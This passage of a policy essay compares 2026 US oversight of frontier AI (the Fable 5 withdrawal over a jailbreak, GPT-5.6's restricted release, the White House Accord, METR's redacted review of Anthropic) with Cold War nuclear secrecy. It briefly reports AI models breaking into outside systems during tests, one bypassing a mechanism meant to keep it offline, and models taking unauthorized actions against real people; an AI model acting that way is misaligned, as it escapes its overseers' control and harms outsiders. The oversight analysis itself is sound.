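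The evidence behind the letter was also disputed. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes an unnamed senior official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

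Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the Amazon tests on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Fable was good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that defenders had lost a useful tool.

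The public evidence favors Anthropic's claim that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but much of that evidence comes from the company itself, and officials may have known things they could not publish. They also had a reason to worry about a small failure. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and one gap might have been a sign of others. NASA's managers had made the opposite mistake before the *Challenger* launch, when they kept flying with damaged O-rings because each earlier shuttle had come back.

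In June Anthropic had to persuade officials that its model was safe. Putting the burden of proof on the company is usually safer, but it works badly if the company has not seen the full case against it and nobody has said how much risk is too much. The NSA's benchmark did not yet exist, and Anthropic warned that a general rule of withdrawing models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release in the industry. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government also lacked proportionate remedies. It shut down both products worldwide over concern about one technique.

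On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to customers worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to assign staff to work with government testers, and to provide computing power for their research, all of which would have been optional under the June 2 order.

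### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still off the market, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

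OpenAI agreed and began the preview on June 26 with around 20 organizations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that officials would decide on customers case by case and that their criteria were unclear. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

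As far as is publicly known, officials cited no legal power. Sam Altman began his announcement of the limited preview with the words "Bad news." OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and the best way to reach a wider release, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

A slow release can be a sensible precaution because it gives trusted users time to fix their software before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic had chosen on its own to restrict its earlier Mythos model in much the same way that spring, but in OpenAI's case, officials influenced both how much risk to accept and which organizations benefited first. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who gives one political party early access before an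 election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but without published criteria, outsiders would struggle to detect favoritism.

### The Pentagon and acceptable use

The Defense Department had been in conflict with Anthropic since February over how a customer may use a model it has bought. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude, its family of models, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the government refused any restrictions. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which marks a supplier as a danger to the systems that depend on it. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for AI services on classified systems a day after the government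 acted against Anthropic.

This power covered only purchasing, so Anthropic could still sell models to the public. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The concern has some basis because an AI developer, unlike a bomb manufacturer, can change its product after delivery. If the developer retrains a model or changes its filters, an officer might find that the model refuses a task it performed the week before.

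In August a federal court in California found that the government had violated the Constitution by designating Anthropic in retaliation for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. That ruling does not cancel the first, because the two designations are separate. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

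The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept the same division of authority that the nuclear weapons laboratories had accepted. The laboratories could refuse to certify a new bomb, but they had no say over where the armed services kept it or whether the president ordered its use. Anthropic tried to keep a say over use, but its bargaining position was weaker than DuPont's had been at Hanford because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI.

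The dispute also left officials open to the suspicion that they had imposed the June export controls to punish a critic, though they may have acted purely out of concern about cyberattacks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June 12 letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic from its building. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The two departments were also at odds, since Commerce wanted Anthropic to control its model more tightly, while the Pentagon saw the company's control over its models as the danger.

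### The White House Accord

In August, officials reviewed the voluntary framework with leading AI companies but did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The next public step came on September 29, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

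*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. News reports at the time named Musk's company as xAI, while the White House listed SpaceX in December. Amazon, whose researchers had prompted the June withdrawal, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft.

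The text is about a page long and calls for four layers of control:

- Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
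- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of the practices and existing controls had not always worked. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

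The accord contained no dates at first. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

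The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

None of the four layers includes the power to halt a release. An auditor can find that a company's controls don't work, but must then rely on the board to act, much as the AEC's advisory panel could only write to the commissioners about Fermi 1. Each company also hires its own auditor. NASA's safety staff had a similar weakness, because they depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. The accord could still be useful, because a board that has received a critical written audit will find it harder to claim later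 that it didn't know about a problem.

### Voluntary partnership or licensing without a statute

The administration presents all this as a partnership with industry, and several facts support that view. The June order explicitly rules out licensing, OpenAI says it limited its release in response to a request, and the six companies signed the accord though no law required them to. A developer that wants to sell to hospitals and banks may welcome a federal test that reassures its customers. In July the Congressional Research Service saw the order as broadly continuing a policy of voluntary evaluations and partnerships.

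Critics on the left and the right think the government has in effect created a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, and that the June 12 letter implicitly threatens every other developer. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar argument on June 26. When Trump signed the order, its author had predicted that the testing program would turn into compulsory approval, and he or she considered the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases proof. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also asks how voluntary the review could be after the export controls.

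These readings are easier to judge one step at a time, so the table shows who could refuse at each step, whether the government had published a standard, and where a company could appeal.

| Step | Legal power | Who could refuse | Published standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, June 2 | President's authority over federal agencies | The developer | None; the benchmark is classified | None under the order |
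| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export control law | Nobody, without breaking a federal directive | None for how serious a jailbreak must be | Talks with officials, or a lawsuit |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | None cited | OpenAI, at unknown cost | None | No formal decision to appeal |
| Supply-chain designation | Procurement and supply-chain law | Anthropic could refuse the terms but not the designation | None on which uses a supplier may restrict | Federal courts, with conflicting results |
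| White House Accord, September 29 | None | Each company | Four general layers; companies set the details | None, since there is no penalty |

Only the export controls gave the government authority to stop a public release, and it used them against one company for 18 days. The Fable episode matters for the other steps because it changed the possible consequences of refusing a request. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after officials switched off a rival's best model. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note, which is very likely, but nobody has shown that fear was the deciding reason it agreed. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since in August it slowed the release of Astra on its own initiative and told the White House.

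The government's handling of GPT-5.6 can fairly be called "licensing", since officials approved first a list of customers and then a general release. The term is less accurate for the industry as a whole. No rule requires companies to ask before releasing a model, and the accord gives officials no power to block anything. Officials also reportedly left models that anyone can download out of the August framework.

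In another respect, calling this system "licensing" is too generous, because a real licensing system protects the applicant and the public. The labor unions that opposed Fermi 1 lost in the Supreme Court, but they had a formal permit to challenge and a legal test to argue about. A hospital that lost access to Fable in June received neither the government's reasons nor a hearing, and people who thought GPT-5.6 was too dangerous to release in July didn't get a hearing either.

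Many of the critics want the government to keep the power. Anthropic said on the day of the withdrawal that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act would begin to set rules for federal oversight. Shortly before the June 12 letter, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if a third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favoritism. The auditors due by December 31 could make such assessments, but under the accord they report to the board of the company that hired them.

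## Secrecy and outside oversight

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not publish its evidence. Customers could not tell whether officials were hiding a dangerous technique from hackers or protecting a weak decision from criticism. People outside the Cold War nuclear programs had the same problem for decades. Investigators have since opened many of those programs' files and can now explain the reasons for the secrecy in several cases.

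### Restricted Data and compartmentalization

The 1946 law that created the AEC also created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the material inside them, and the use of that material to generate energy. The rule that makes such information secret from the start is not limited to government employees. Read literally, it bars a physicist who works out part of a bomb design at home from publishing it.

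The government relied on that reading in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

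Compartmentalization kept information even from people with clearance. In the Manhattan Project, Groves wanted each worker to know whatever the job required and nothing more. He thought this kept people focused on their work and limited what any one spy could steal.

Secrecy also created a danger at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers were enriching uranium without knowing how a chain reaction starts. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, found that they planned to store enriched uranium in water in quantities that might have started one. They knew how much metal a bomb needed, but nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount is enough to start a chain reaction. Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to help, recalled that the Army let him explain the physics only after he delivered a message from Oppenheimer saying that Los Alamos could not accept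 responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers were told.

Groves kept politicians out too. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime spending, asked about the project's unexplained plants, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the subject. Truman got a full briefing in April 1945, after becoming president. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history of the spies in the project, concludes that the project's leaders prioritized avoiding domestic political oversight over preventing espionage. Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material, and two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb.

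Groves did allow one large disclosure, Henry Smyth's official account of the project, which the Army released days after Hiroshima. Its supporters believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what people could discuss. Groves worried that uncontrolled leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress." But Soviet engineers used Smyth's account as a checklist of problems to solve. Even a well-chosen release can help a rival, and an official who wants to hide a mistake can always cite that risk.

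### The 1947 memorandum on human experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it, which would help them set limits for workers. On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC sent a memorandum headed "Medical Experiments on Humans" to H. A. Fidler, who dealt with declassification. Haywood wanted no document released if it referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." Staff were to classify such documents as secret (quoted in Deseret News, 1994).

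The memorandum became public because President Clinton appointed an advisory committee in 1994 to investigate the experiments. According to a note in the committee's 1995 report, in the US Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* collection, Fidler observed within a month of the instruction that the declassification staff were reading "human experiment" very strictly. They applied the term even to routine checks on workers at the plants.

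In November 1947 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions for future experiments. Doctors had to have a reasonable hope of helping the patient and get the patient's informed consent in writing. According to the committee's account, the 17 plutonium injections given before the AEC first set out its terms met neither condition. The new conditions therefore gave officials another reason to keep the injections secret, because releasing the reports would have invited the public reaction the AEC feared.

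The committee accepted that a government should withhold information that might jeopardize the resolution of an intense national crisis. But it complained, in a chapter posted on the US Department of Energy website, that officials could make the same claim about information that might cause embarrassment or legal liability, and so hide the matters that most needed public discussion. The AEC had also kept secret some of its rules for deciding what was secret, so an outsider who suspected an official of misusing one of these secret rules could not check the official's decision against it.

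The committee had a presidential mandate and help from the agencies that held the files, which gave it access that almost no earlier critic had. Even so, it found important gaps in the records, according to the US Department of Energy copy of its introduction. It was formed 47 years after Haywood's memorandum, when many of the patients were dead.

### Kyshtym and Windscale

On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals, after its cooling system failed and the waste dried out. Radioactive material fell along a strip about 300 kilometers long. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. The authorities moved some 10,000 people, many of them only after a year or more. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city that served the plant did not appear on maps.

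The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in London, had mentioned it in a magazine article in 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. Medvedev then collected papers from Soviet scientific journals on how radioactivity moves through lakes, fish and forests. The papers left out the location, but the species they listed pointed to the Urals, and the contaminated areas were far too large for a planned experiment.

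American intelligence had received reports of the accident by the early 1960s. The CIA released some of them in 1977, after a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. The agency may have withheld the reports to protect its informants, though critics suspected that it also wanted to protect the American nuclear industry. Because both governments kept quiet, other people who stored nuclear waste in tanks missed a useful warning. In 1990, US officials were still trying to find out whether some of the tanks at Hanford could explode.

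Less than two weeks after Kyshtym, a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, which made plutonium for British bombs. The government could not hide the accident because it had to ban the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's first atomic bomb, finished an official inquiry within weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld Penney's report and gave Parliament a shorter account that left out part of the explanation.

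Macmillan withheld Penney's full report for diplomatic reasons. The American law that created Restricted Data had cut Britain off from US nuclear secrets, and he was close to persuading Washington to share them again. He feared that Penney's detailed account of the failings at Windscale would help opponents of the deal in Congress. Congress changed the law in 1958. The published account admitted that the reactor had too few instruments, but it also blamed the operators' judgment. Without Penney's evidence, outsiders could not tell whether that blame was fair, and the government did not release his full report until 1988.

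British residents at least knew within days that they should not drink the milk. The villagers near Mayak had no free press, opposition party or independent scientists to ask. Both governments hid the causes, and the withheld facts would not have been much help to an enemy trying to build a bomb.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

An overseer with security clearance can examine secrets without making them public. The US Congress tried this with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which it created in 1946 with nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." The committee had its own cleared staff and classified files and, unusually for a joint committee, could send bills directly to both houses.

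Late in 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. The law required the weapons to stay in American custody. At one base, the visitors found allied fighter planes on alert with American bombs already attached, and one young American soldier with a rifle to stop anyone from taking off without permission.

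Agnew took the problem to Sandia, where engineers had designed a lock that would interrupt the arming circuit until someone entered a code. The committee sent President Kennedy a secret report in February 1961. Some officers objected that a lock might fail or cause delays in wartime. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks, later called permissive action links, for the American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe.

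No journalist could have done this, because the location of the weapons was secret and an article about the lone guard might have helped a thief. The members had a legal right to enter the bases, they had a physicist with them who understood what they were seeing, and the president had to take them seriously. The order covered only the weapons in Europe, but the episode is the best Cold War example of people using their access to secrets to reduce a danger the public could not know about.

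The committee also wanted the nuclear program to grow, and its leaders pressed for the hydrogen bomb, more reactors and Hyman Rickover's submarines. Some members used their access to demand tighter secrecy. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, covers the summer 1949 investigations in which Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the AEC's chairman of gross mismanagement. Most of his complaints were about lax security, including a small quantity of missing uranium, rather than hazards to workers or neighbors.

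In 1964 the committee asked the AEC to update an old estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident. The AEC's consultants calculated that the worst case might kill 45,000 people. Publishing this calculation would have made reactors harder to sell, though it would not have helped anyone build a weapon. The AEC did not publish the study, and the committee did not force it to. Critics obtained the papers in 1973 through the Freedom of Information Act.

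Overseers with clearance can also be barred from discussing what they learn. This is a likely reason the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy returned the Atomic Energy Commission's confidential letter about the Fermi 1 reactor in 1956, since keeping it would have required the committee to stay silent about its contents. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, partly because many members thought it had grown too close to the industry.

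### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988, after years of reports about contamination and decaying equipment, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the weapons plants. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's consent, and technical staff with security clearances inspect the plants. The board does not oversee naval reactors.

The board can only make recommendations. When it sends one to the secretary of energy, the secretary must publicly accept or reject it and give reasons. If the board finds an imminent threat to health or safety, it must also tell the president. In 1994, for example, the board warned that the department had stopped making plutonium but had left unstable liquids and scrap in tanks and containers never meant for long-term storage. The department accepted the recommendation and started a program to make the material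 safe.

The board's power to publish warnings is weaker than stop authority, but it works well under secrecy. The board can study a classified process and publish a warning that describes the hazard but not the bomb. A secretary who ignores the warning has to explain why in writing, and a member of Congress or a newspaper can use that explanation later.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has still depended for access on the Department of Energy, which it oversees. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which narrowed the facilities and documents it would open to the board. Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access in 2019. An administration can still weaken oversight without repealing the law if it can leave the board's seats empty. In 2025 the board fell below the three members it needs for a quorum and could not vote on new recommendations, though its staff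 continued to inspect.

### Trade secrets and system cards

AI companies protect their secrets under trade secret law. It generally covers information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, including training methods, data and the size of a model. The owner can publish this information at any time. A rival that works out the same method independently may use or describe it, whereas Morland could not lawfully print what he had worked out for himself about the hydrogen bomb.

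An AI company therefore has wide freedom to choose what outsiders see. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The company cited both the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such models, but readers could not tell how much each reason mattered. An AEC official who cited national security at least had to apply a classification rule, even if the rule itself was sometimes secret.

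OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4. A system card, usually released alongside a model, describes the developer's tests, the dangers it found and the safeguards it added. Other leading developers publish them too, and they contain more information about hazards than the Atomic Energy Commission gave people living near its plants. But the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the summary.

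System cards also tend to appear when a model goes on sale, and companies use their strongest models internally before that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out how much this matters when judging the speed of research at Anthropic. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

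### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders need an invitation to see unreleased models. METR, the nonprofit that had checked Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration, has worked under several sets of terms. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, it studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except in the cases it noted.

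Evaluators have used this access to criticize the developers that granted it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence a writer, but the public at least knew about this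 one.

Anthropic promised METR's team broader access, similar to an employee's, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company. Anthropic said it would not simply publish the evidence because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power.

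By then METR had already begun its largest study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access was better than METR had expected, but that Anthropic could decline any request and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

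METR published its findings on November 5. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. They would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. It lists the kinds of important evidence they could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration is likely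 to continue.

METR's conclusion is firmer than the evidence that remained public can support on its own. That evidence is mainly a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable calculations give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe that little had changed. Accepting METR's conclusion therefore requires trusting METR, which itself said that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

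Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its current Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to publish its most worrying conclusions, so the redactions did not obviously hide bad news, but they did hide the grounds for those conclusions.

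The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version, as Brinsa describes it, gave a best estimate of just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it judged that the public account understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

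Publishing the missing sentence would probably not have helped a competitor train a model. Anthropic may have left it out to keep the summary simple, and no public evidence shows that anyone meant to mislead. Still, the omission made the company's position look safer than its own staff believed it was. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, requested the full METR report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the missing material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter under the same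 title, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. He wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

The AEC had a legal duty to inform the Joint Committee. A Commons committee can demand papers but has little power to force a foreign company to hand them over. The US Congress could issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed and Mowshowitz recommends.

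Companies can withhold access to models as well as documents. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Weeks earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. No public evidence connects the two events. But unlike a federal inspector at a weapons plant, an institute that relies on invitations has to consider whether a critical finding will keep it from being invited again.

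### The unpublished federal framework

The US government has its own access to new models through the review that Executive Order 14409 set up, and it has been more secretive about that review than the companies have been about their safety frameworks. The White House says it finished the review's unpublished framework on August 1, 2026, three days before officials presented it to leading AI companies.

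Public information about the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk, but someone familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone's access, and the company's own employees would have limited use of them. The limit on employee use might do more for safety than the other rules because it would restrict the internal use that system cards tend to miss, but outsiders cannot confirm that the limit exists.

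Parts of the review do need to be secret. The test problems in the cyber benchmark might help an attacker, and a developer that had seen them could train a model to do well or badly on them. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that under export controls, officials published the encryption key length or processor speed that required a license while keeping their assessment methods classified. She argues that the government could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger an AI review, along with the number of reviews, how long they took and how they ended.

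De Mooy also writes that, days after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, to stop issuing public reports on them. If this is true, the public lost a source of information just as federal testing became more important. By August, roughly 100 organizations had early access to models, but officials had not published the criteria for choosing those organizations. Publishing the criteria would let a rejected hospital or university see whether officials had treated it fairly, without teaching anyone to attack a network.

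Companies in the briefing know more than their smaller competitors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favors stronger rules, wrote in a public post quoted by Nolan that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over the review so that the public can question it. Civilian control alone would not be enough, since the AEC was a civilian agency when Haywood wrote his memorandum.

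On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies, including the Commerce Department and the White House cyber office. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group had filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. The group asked the court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before a final ruling, and supported the motion with statements from people including California state senator Josh Becker. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

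The Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold properly classified records and confidential business information, so the government may be able to keep much of the framework secret. Those exceptions fit a test problem or a company's technical data better than a statement of legal authority. The Act applies only to federal agencies, so the suit could not have produced Anthropic's private risk report unless an agency held a copy. Even then, the company could have argued that the report was confidential.

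### Telling the two kinds of secret apart

The cases suggest judging secrecy by what an outsider could do with the information. An outsider could hurt people with the design of a plutonium bomb, the position of a lone guard or a working method of breaking into software, so keeping these secret protects dangerous knowledge. Someone who knew that doctors had injected patients with plutonium, or that a waste tank had exploded, could mainly complain, sue, move away or vote differently. Secrecy about such events protects the people who made the decisions.

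Many documents contain both sensitive technical details and embarrassing facts. Penney's report described a plutonium reactor in detail, as well as the failings of the people who ran it. METR's evidence on Anthropic might help a rival and might also embarrass the company. A reader with clearance can often separate the two by removing the technical method and publishing the size of the hazard, the standard that applied and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Whether they will do so depends on how they got access and what happens to unwelcome findings.

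| Overseer | Basis of access | Use of its findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Legal duty on the AEC to inform it | Could write laws and press the president, often in secret | Wanted the program to grow |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Law | Can publish recommendations that the energy secretary must answer | Cannot give orders; needs presidential appointments |
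| METR at Anthropic | Company's invitation | Can publish its conclusions, subject to redactions | Company decides what evidence to release |
| Federal AI reviewers | Companies' voluntary submissions | Advise officials; no published results so far as is known | Rules and threshold are secret |

The Joint Committee had the strongest access and still let the AEC keep its accident estimate private, so a legal right to see secrets is not enough if the overseer shares the program's ambitions. METR has much weaker rights, but it may disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether the missing evidence mattered to the findings, which Cold War overseers could rarely do. Haywood's instruction, by contrast, worked partly because nobody outside knew there were records to ask for.

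Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trusted readers can replace public evidence in AI. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for that. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could mark true or false, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. The Safety Board's engineers could compare a storage tank with established practice, but an AI evaluator has to use judgment, which other researchers can improve only if they can see what it is based on.

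This objection is strongest for general questions, such as how fast AI is improving itself, where many researchers could find errors. It is weaker for specific attack methods, where publication would do harm and a few experts can repeat the test in private. For testing these methods, several independent teams with security clearance would be safer than one, because a single evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

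Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that rivals could learn from the evidence. That will be harder to defend in response to Byrne's request for a confidential copy, because members of Parliament do not train AI models, though they or their staff might leak it. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need to explain why it cannot manage that risk with a reading room and a few cleared advisers, as governments did for nuclear weapons.

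## Who answered for harm

People who learn that a program has harmed them still have to find someone who must answer for it. A court can award damages, a regulator can impose a fine, a legislature can pay compensation, and a manager can lose a job or go to prison. These outcomes may satisfy the victims, but they make later decisions safer only if the people taking the risk expect to bear some of the consequences.

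### Suing the government

Before 1946, someone injured by a careless federal employee usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill for compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act of that year waived part of the government's sovereign immunity. It made the United States liable for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable, with several exceptions. The most important exception for nuclear programs covers "discretionary" functions, meaning decisions that leave room for official judgment, even when officials abuse their discretion.

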